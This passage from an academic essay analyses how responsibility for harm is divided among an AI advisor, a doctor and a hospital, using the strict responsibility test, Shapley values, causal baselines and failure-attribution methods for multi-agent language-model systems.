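Pavel Naumov and several co-authors have studied which procedures leave nobody responsible. Under their strict test, which resembles Baier and colleagues' strategic responsibility, a party is responsible if at some point it could have guaranteed that the harm would not occur.

In *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) apply this test to clemency for prisoners facing execution. In many American states, a prisoner is spared only if a board and then the governor both support it. If the board refuses, the governor cannot save him. The board could not have guaranteed his survival either, since the governor might have refused. So if he turns out to be innocent, neither is responsible for his death under this test, and the same is true if the governor decides first.

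A hospital would create the same gap if it released patients whenever either the AI or the doctor cleared them. Once the AI has wrongly cleared an ill patient, the doctor cannot keep her in the hospital. The AI could not have guaranteed her safety, because the doctor might have cleared her anyway. If both cleared her, each would get half the blame under the Shapley value, but neither would be responsible under the strict test.

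The discharge case has no gap under this test, because the doctor could have admitted the patient. But he could avoid all such harm by never discharging anyone, so under the test he is responsible every time it occurs, however good his reasons for trusting the AI.

Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, prove that in yes-or-no decisions where everybody can see the earlier choices, every possible result has someone responsible for it exactly when the procedure is an *elected dictatorship*. Such a procedure always reaches a point at which one party could force either answer. In one example, a dean can decide a question himself or pass it to three colleagues, who vote on paper ballots. No colleague can settle the vote alone, so none of them is ever responsible. The dean always is, because he could have decided himself. A hospital that let three AI models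 vote on discharges would be in the dean's position. The result fails if there are three possible answers, and they find only a partial version of it when people lack information.

Treating several parties as one can also remove a gap. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* gives an example in which three factories take turns choosing a lake to dump waste in. Each can use only two of the three lakes, and the fish in a lake die if two factories choose it. A company that owns the last two factories can always save the fish, so it is responsible if they die. A company that owns the first two cannot always save them, and a gap remains. In the hospital where clearance from either the AI or the doctor is enough to release a patient, the gap would close if the hospital answered for both, since it could have stopped both.

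The same paper recommends procedures that make at least two parties responsible for every harm, to protect against an unreliable AI. Jiang and Naumov regard this as a fault, because each party may blame the other or wait for the other to act. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the parties expect to split the blame, since that gives each less reason to be careful. If each instead expects to answer in full for its own failure, as Zimmerman's view implies, a second party adds protection without making the first less careful.

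### The hospital as a party

List argues that some organizations are responsible in their own right. An organization qualifies if it can judge right and wrong and act on its judgments, has access to the information it needs, and controls its choices. A hospital that reviews its mistakes and can change its discharge rules plausibly meets all three.

List's main example, taken from Pettit, is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the operating company, yet the law held nobody responsible to a degree that matched the harm. List would hold the company itself responsible. Its members may also be responsible for what they did as managers, directors who approved decisions, or designers of its procedures, but he sees no reason why their responsibility should add up to the company's. On this view, nobody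 has to divide the hospital's 19% in the discharge case among the managers.

List allows that some responsibility gaps may not be filled by any group. If pedestrians are injured in a stampede that nobody could have foreseen, there may be no one responsible. The crowd has no way of making decisions, so it cannot be responsible for the injuries either. The same is true of the AI, the doctor and the hospital taken together, unless they have some shared way of deciding. Treating all three as one agent would also leave open who should pay.

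### What happens when parties merge

Counting the AI and the hospital as one party in the discharge case raises the doctor's Shapley share from 49% to 56%, although nobody has acted differently. Alone, the merged party could have lowered the probability of harm by 0.8. The doctor alone could have lowered it by 0.9, and the two together could have done no better. If the merged party corrects its conduct first, it contributes 0.8 and the doctor adds 0.1. If the doctor goes first, he contributes 0.9 and the merged party adds nothing. Averaged over the two orders, the merged party contributes 0.4 and the doctor 0.5, which is 56% of the 0.9 total.

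Other ways of drawing the boundaries also change the result.

| How we count the parties | Shares |
|---|---|
| All three separately | AI 32%, hospital 19%, doctor 49% |
| AI and hospital as one | AI and hospital 44%, doctor 56% |
| Hospital and doctor as one | AI 39%, hospital and doctor 61% |
| AI and doctor as one | AI and doctor 75%, hospital 25% |
| AI as two companies, either of which could have corrected the advice | The two companies 45%, hospital 15%, doctor 39% |

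In each merger, the share of the blame rises for the party left out. The Shapley value treats the merged pair as one party, so a party that had a third of the blame for a harm gets half when the other two merge. Giving the merged party twice the doctor's weight doesn't restore the original figures, because it lowers the doctor's share to 41%.

Someone who thinks a party's responsibility depends only on its own relation to the harm will find this a serious objection. A merger between the vendor and the hospital has nothing to do with how the doctor treated his patient. We can avoid the problem by assigning a share to each decision and then adding up the shares for whoever owns them. The advice, the missing check and the discharge would keep their shares of 32%, 19% and 49%, and a company that owned both the AI and the hospital would hold 51%. But we still have to decide what counts as a separate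 decision, and the last row of the table shows how much that can matter.

### Who holds the AI's share

Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, describe a lawsuit that is partly about the role of an AI's advice. In 2023, families of deceased patients sued UnitedHealth, an American health insurer, over an algorithm called nH Predict. They alleged that the algorithm denied care that physicians had approved and that the company knew the algorithm had a 90% error rate. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says the algorithm was only a guide and people made every coverage decision. Even if that is true, someone may still be responsible for the guidance the algorithm gave.

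Killoran and Park hold that an AI cannot be morally responsible, because it lacks intention, moral understanding and the ability to make amends. On this view the AI is a tool, and its share passes to the people and companies behind it. Jiang and Naumov also suggest that, for now, responsibility should probably pass to an AI's owners and manufacturers. For a harm of $1 million, the AI's share in the discharge case is about $324,000, and a contract between the vendor and the hospital should state who pays it. The vendor could agree to pay if the AI made more errors than its published tests showed, and the hospital could agree to pay if it used the AI on patients unlike those in the tests. The contract would settle the matter only between the vendor and the hospital, and it should not limit whom the patient can sue, because she never signed it.

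We can also say that the AI has causal responsibility but no moral responsibility. Its 32% share then describes how the harm came about, and nobody is automatically to blame for that share. The contract could treat causal and moral responsibility separately. The vendor might pay part of the damages whenever a review found that wrong advice had probably changed a decision, even if the vendor had been careful. Stronger measures, such as ending the contract, would require evidence that the vendor had hidden or ignored the AI's errors.

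In *Group agency and artificial intelligence*, List (2021) tentatively defends the more radical position that an AI system could itself be responsible if it met certain conditions, as he does for companies. But a responsible AI with no money could not compensate anyone, so the contract would still need a company or an insurer to pay.

*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability* reports that List would allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if designers made it capable of moral conduct or an agreement transferred liability to fill any gap. The paper argues that requiring moral AI is too demanding, and that a transfer agreement can plausibly fill a gap only if there is already an independent reason to hold a group responsible. Signing such an agreement can make a vendor owe money without, by itself, making the vendor blameworthy.

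The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn can create a responsibility gap, because it would be unjust to hold their makers and users responsible for behavior they could not predict or control. But a vendor that cannot foresee a particular error can still know the system's error rate when it chooses to sell it. Killoran and Park make a similar point about aviation and medicines, where investigators can rarely trace every step but can still hold people responsible for decisions about design and use.

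Even if Matthias is right about blame, the parties can agree in advance who will pay. With the error rates used earlier, the AI wrongly clears 40 of every 1,000 patients, and 36 of those come to harm without a second check. If each harm cost $10,000, a vendor that accepted the AI's 32% share would owe about $117 for each patient assessed, which it could include in its price. The hospital would then have a financial reason to prefer a more accurate AI.

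Others think AI creates no special responsibility gap. Daniel Tigard argues that no such gap exists, because responsibility is a richer and more flexible idea than the argument for a gap assumes. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the supposed gap is the older problem of many hands or of collective agency. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, similarly trace much of the debate to an old disagreement about the role reactions such as resentment should play in a theory of responsibility.

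If these philosophers are right, the contract needs to name who tests the AI on the hospital's own patients, who tells the doctors about its errors, and who can switch it off, but it needs no special clause for harms that nobody could have foreseen.

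## What the advice is compared with, and whether the answer can be known

A vendor that has agreed to pay the AI's share of a $1 million harm owes about $324,000 if we compare the AI's recommendation with correct advice, but about $139,000 if we compare it with no advice. The alternative we compare the advice with is called the *baseline*. Every account of responsibility needs one, because whether advice made a difference depends on what would have replaced it.

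The accounts set the baseline differently. Under the but-for test and Halpern's modified definition, the baseline can be any alternative that would have prevented the harm, which usually means correct advice. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use whichever alternative gives the party the most blame. The Shapley value requires someone to decide what acting rightly would have been. Douer and Meyer's entropy share has an implicit baseline, what the AI recommends for other patients, so advice that never varies counts as having no influence. The mathematics doesn't determine which baseline to use. Triantafyllou and colleagues, who split up the effect of a missed override in the sepsis simulation, note that any valid action can serve as the reference.

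### Correct advice, competent advice and silence

The choice of baseline can reverse a verdict in the discharge case. The middle row of the table assumes that a competent AI would wrongly clear one in five patients like this one, so the probability of harm with its advice would be 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.34.

| Baseline | Probability of harm | Probability that the advice made the difference, given the harm | AI's Shapley share | Hospital's share | Doctor's share |
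|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct advice | 0.2 | 0.7/0.9 = 78% | 32% | 19% | 49% |
| A competent AI's advice | 0.34 | 0.56/0.9 = 62% | 26% | 20% | 54% |
| No advice | 0.6 | 0.3/0.9 = 33% | 14% | 22% | 64% |

When the advice is compared with no advice, the Shapley values are 0.125 for the AI, 0.2 for the hospital and 0.575 for the doctor. A court asking whether the advice more likely than not made the difference would answer yes if it compared the advice with correct or competent advice, but no if it compared it with no advice.

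The best argument for comparing the AI's advice with correct advice is that the hospital bought the AI to find patients who should stay, including those whom doctors would otherwise send home. Similarly, a smoke alarm's manufacturer would have a poor defense if it pointed out that a family whose alarm failed during a fire was no worse off than if they had never owned one.

However, this baseline treats failing to help as doing harm. If the AI had made no recommendation about this patient, the probability of discharge would have been 0.6, compared with 0.2 after correct advice, so the AI's silence would have made the difference in two-thirds of the resulting harms. By the same reasoning, a company that could have sold the hospital an accurate AI but never did would also be a cause. To rule this out, we need some account of the AI's duty.

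A competent AI is a fairer baseline than a perfect one because nobody can build an AI that is always right. It also resembles the ordinary test of negligence, which compares what happened with what reasonable care would have achieved. But somebody has to establish how well a competent AI would have done on patients like this one. The verdict may depend on the answer, because the advice more likely than not made the difference only if a competent AI would have recommended admission for more than about 64% of such patients.

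*CausalLoss-Fin* (Sharma, 2026) uses a similar baseline for software agents that handle payment problems. It compares each agent with the best policy that uses no hidden information, and separately counts the losses that even this policy would have suffered. On 6.9% of the tasks, an agent did better than the baseline, so the loss attributed to it was negative.

Comparing the advice with silence measures how much the AI added to the risk. Most doctors would have discharged this patient even if the AI had recommended nothing, and it seems unfair to blame the AI for a mistake they were already going to make. The weakness of this comparison is that doctors who are used to warnings may take silence to mean that the patient is well, in which case the rate of 0.6 already includes some of the AI's influence.

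Another option is to compare the AI with an unaided doctor in a hospital that never bought it. If the hospital dropped its second check when it installed the AI, the comparison should include that check. Assuming that unaided doctors discharge as often as doctors whose AI is silent, the probability that this patient would have escaped harm is 6/9, or 67%, twice the figure for a silent AI without the check. The whole increase comes from the check, so it counts against the hospital more than the AI.

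The unaided human is a good baseline for judging whether the hospital should have introduced the AI. With the error rates used earlier, 6.8% of all patients are harmed when the hospital has the AI and no check. With the check and no AI, 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 6% would be harmed, so replacing the check with the AI made patients slightly less safe. But this comparison is little help in judging a single recommendation, and it becomes harder to make as doctors lose the habit of working without the AI.

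The baseline should therefore depend on what each party was supposed to do, as it does in the English cases on the scope of an advisor's duty. If the hospital relied on the AI to catch mistaken discharges, its advice should be compared with competent advice. If the AI was an optional second opinion, silence is easier to defend as the baseline. A contract that divides the cost of harm should state which baseline applies, because the parties will disagree about it after a patient is hurt.

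### Why one case does not reveal the answer

Even if everyone agrees on the baseline, nobody can observe what this doctor would have done under it. We want what Judea Pearl called the *probability of necessity*, which is the probability that the outcome would not have happened without the event, given that both happened. The 78% and 33% are probabilities of necessity, but they depend on the assumption that no doctor reacts against the advice. Without that assumption, different mixtures of doctors produce the same discharge rates.

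| How doctors respond | Original mixture | Another mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Discharge whether the AI recommends discharge or admission | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Do as the AI recommends | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Do the opposite | 0 | 0.1 |
| Admit whatever the AI recommends | 0.1 | 0 |
| *Discharge rate after wrong advice* | *0.9* | *0.9* |
| *Discharge rate after correct advice* | *0.2* | *0.2* |
| *Probability that correct advice would have changed a discharge* | *78%* | *89%* |

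Once a doctor has followed the wrong advice, his decision doesn't show which mixture he came from. A larger sample of doctors wouldn't help, because both mixtures predict exactly the same rates.

We can still set limits. Let p be the discharge rate after the actual advice and q the rate under the baseline, for comparable patients. The share of doctors who would discharge in both situations cannot be more than q or less than p + q − 1. This gives

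max(0, (p − q)/p) ≤ probability of necessity ≤ min(1, (1 − q)/p)

*Monotonicity* is the assumption that no doctor would discharge the patient under the baseline but admit the patient after the actual advice. If it holds, and p is at least as large as q, the lower limit is the exact answer.

In the discharge case, the probability of necessity is between 78% and 89% when the wrong advice is compared with correct advice, and between 33% and 44% when it is compared with silence. The choice of baseline therefore affects the result much more than the unknown mixture of doctors does. A patient's lawyer may not need to assume monotonicity, because the lower limit is above 50% whenever the wrong advice more than doubles the discharge rate, as it does compared with correct advice.

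Sometimes the limits are too wide to be useful. In the Dane County trial, seeing the formula's recommendation of cash bail raised the rate at which judges imposed it from 43% to 52%. If a judge saw the recommendation and imposed cash bail, the probability that the judge would not have done so without seeing it is between 17% and 100%. Assuming monotonicity, meaning that seeing the recommendation never leads a judge to decide against cash bail, would reduce this range to 17%, but a few judges who reacted against the recommendation would make the assumption false.

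Doctors who do the opposite of the advice made up about half a percent of those in the endoscopy study. If they were equally rare in the discharge case, the probability of necessity compared with correct advice would be 78.3%, so assuming monotonicity would cause negligible error.

Estimating p and q from a hospital's ordinary records is a bigger problem. The AI tends to recommend admission for patients who look sicker, and doctors would admit many of them anyway, so comparing these patients with the ones it cleared would exaggerate the effect of the advice. In 2000, Jin Tian and Pearl published more general limits that combine ordinary records with experimental results.

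### Decisions with more than two options

A doctor choosing among several treatments can respond to advice in many more ways. Triantafyllou and colleagues faced this problem when they measured how much of an AI's effect on sepsis patients passed through the clinician. They showed that neither observed behavior nor experimental data determines the answer.

They therefore assume *noise monotonicity*. In their model, each decision depends on what the party sees and on a hidden number that stands for everything else affecting the choice. The possible choices have a fixed order, and a higher hidden number never leads to a choice lower in that order. If f(s, u) is the choice of a party that sees s and has hidden number u, then

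f(s, u₁) ≤ f(s, u₂) whenever u₁ < u₂, for every s

In the discharge case, the hidden number could be how willing a doctor is to discharge patients, spread evenly from 0 to 1. After wrong advice, he discharges this patient if his number is above 0.1. The threshold is 0.4 if the AI gives no advice and 0.8 after correct advice. These thresholds produce exactly the four types of doctor in the original table.

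The assumption is reasonable for doctors who differ mainly in how cautious they are, but it is harder to defend when the options have no natural order. Suppose half of doctors give fluids and half give vasopressors after one recommendation, while half give fluids and half use a ventilator after another. If the order is fluids, vasopressors, ventilator, the assumption implies that every doctor who gave fluids after the first recommendation would also have given them after the second. If the order is vasopressors, fluids, ventilator, it implies that all of those doctors would have used a ventilator instead. The probability that the recommendation made the difference for these doctors is therefore 0% or 100%, depending on which order somebody chooses.

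Triantafyllou and colleagues found in a simulation that using the wrong order could make their estimates much less accurate, although reversing the correct order reduced accuracy only slightly. They also proved that for any order, some noise-monotonic model fits the observed behavior. Two expert witnesses could therefore choose different orders, and no data about behavior could show which was right.

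### Evidence worth recording

The most useful record would be the provisional plan suggested earlier, which the doctor writes down before he sees the advice. This assumes monotonicity and that he would have followed the plan without the advice. If he had planned to admit the patient, he is a doctor who discharges only when told to, so the advice made the difference compared with either correct advice or silence. If he had planned to discharge her, the advice made no difference compared with silence, but there is still a 4/6 probability that correct advice would have stopped him. Knowing the plan can therefore change the probability that the advice made a difference compared with silence from 33% to either 0% or 100%. However, doctors who have written down a plan may become less willing to change their minds, which would alter the response rates.

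Randomly withholding the advice, as in the Dane County trial, lets researchers compare it only with no advice. Comparing correct advice with wrong advice is harder, because a hospital cannot deliberately give doctors wrong advice about ill patients. If it had two AIs of similar accuracy, it could instead show the doctor one AI's recommendation, chosen at random. When the AIs disagreed about a patient who later proved to be ill, chance would have determined whether the doctor saw the correct advice. The hospital could then compare discharge rates between these two groups of patients.

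These trials show how doctors respond on average, so investigators have to combine them with a log of the individual case. The log should record when the doctor opened the file and when they opened the recommendation. It should also include the AI's exact input, the model version and any random settings, so that investigators can run the AI again.

### When investigators can rerun the advisor

Engineers already rerun teams of *language-model agents*, programs that use language models to plan and carry out tasks together. Finding which agent caused a failure, and at which step, is called *failure attribution*. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a failure-attribution benchmark of 184 failures from 127 systems. Three experts spent about 84 hours labeling the failures and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their own labels.

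Zhang and colleagues define a *decisive error* as a step whose correction would turn the failure into a success, provided the later steps were also corrected. If several steps qualify, the earliest one counts. In the case of the AI and the doctor, responsibility would always fall on the AI, because its recommendation came first and a doctor who then acted correctly would have saved the patient. The rule may help someone looking for the first thing to fix, but it assigns no responsibility to anyone who acts later.

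The best of the original methods identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases and the decisive step in only 14.2%. Later in 2025, *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues) reported up to 36.2% for steps. Its method used a different baseline, testing whether the task would have succeeded if an agent had performed normally. By October 2026, *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues) had reached 72.3% for agents and 52.7% for steps by tracing how each step used information from earlier ones. In runs of 33 to 130 steps, however, it found only 17.2% of the decisive steps. In November, *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang) improved on the most accurate rival methods tested by about 2 to 3 percentage points, while processing much less text.

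These figures depend heavily on which language model does the judging. Giving a model the whole log and asking for the decisive step worked in 18% of cases in one of the tests by Deng and colleagues, and in about 42% when *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) tested it with a different model.

There may also be no single right answer. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026), three experts independently marked the faulty steps in 289 runs, and they differed in up to about 60% of cases. In one example, one analyst thought the agents should have started by searching the web and another thought starting with code was acceptable, so they blamed different steps. This is the baseline problem again, because the analysts disagreed about what should have happened instead.

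One solution is to insert a known error into a successful run. Deng and colleagues identified 80.3% of the decisive steps in 300 such cases. But inserted errors can leave traces. Guo and colleagues found that in 636 of 811 runs, the inserted step was the only one that did not match the system's own record of its instructions. They removed that record before testing their method.

Rerunning the agents avoids relying on labels. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, keeps everything before a chosen step as it was, has the same model make that step again, and lets the run continue. Repeating this many times shows how much the probability of a bad outcome changes. The method works as follows:

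1. Resample each step in turn and measure the change in outcomes.
2. Find the latest step at which resampling still makes a statistically clear difference. This is the point at which the run became committed to the bad outcome.
3. If several steps may have caused the failure together, use the Shapley value to divide it among them.

The second stage is necessary because resampling an early, harmless step also changes everything that follows, including the real mistake. Shah tested the method on artificial cases with known causes. In a case where two steps had to go wrong together to cause the failure, the method gave those steps scores of 0.44 and 0.45 and gave an irrelevant third step a score near zero.

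Resampling compares the AI with its own usual behavior. If the AI would wrongly recommend discharging this patient in 20% of reruns, the mistake was partly bad luck, and resampling would often correct it. If the AI would make the same mistake every time, resampling changes nothing and the AI appears to have had no effect. Shah's software can also force a chosen action, so an investigator could substitute correct advice, but would then again be choosing what to compare the AI's advice with.

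*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses reruns to test whether a model can diagnose another agent's failure. The model proposes one replacement action, and the original agent continues from there five times. To allow for lucky second attempts, Canale and Soulis subtract the success rate of reruns in which the agent repeats its original action. On 62 failures, the best model raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points. They caution that a repair can work at a step other than the one where the failure began. A doctor can likewise save a patient from bad advice that came from someone else.

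A rerun is useful only if it restores the original situation. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) restored a simulated environment from apparently identical snapshots at 24 points. The continuations differed from the original run at 9 points when the simulated tools failed 5% of the time, and at 20 points when they failed 20% of the time. The restored copies all agreed with one another, so comparing them would not have revealed the problem. The snapshots had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers, and once the researchers restored it, every continuation matched. They criticize Shah for not reporting how closely his reruns match the original.

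Reruns can also miss causes outside the agents. Sharma tested cases in which payment messages arrived late or not at all. A method that varied only the agent's actions attributed the loss to the agent every time. Correcting the action it identified recovered none of the money, while restoring the right messages recovered all of it. If a blood test result never reached a hospital's AI, rerunning the AI without it could make a fault in the hospital's network look like a fault in the AI. The log should therefore record which expected inputs never reached the AI.

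Investigators can measure how often the AI would have given this patient correct advice, but no record lets them rerun the doctor. His account of what he would otherwise have done is weak evidence, because he has seen the advice and knows what happened to the patient, so they have to estimate his response from other doctors. Suppose the AI would have recommended admission in 80% of reruns, and correct advice would have changed the doctor's decision with probability 7/9. The probability that another run of the AI would have saved the patient is then 0.8 × 7/9, or 62%. With a plan the doctor had written down before seeing the advice, the probability would be 80% if he had planned to admit her and 53% if he had planned to discharge her.
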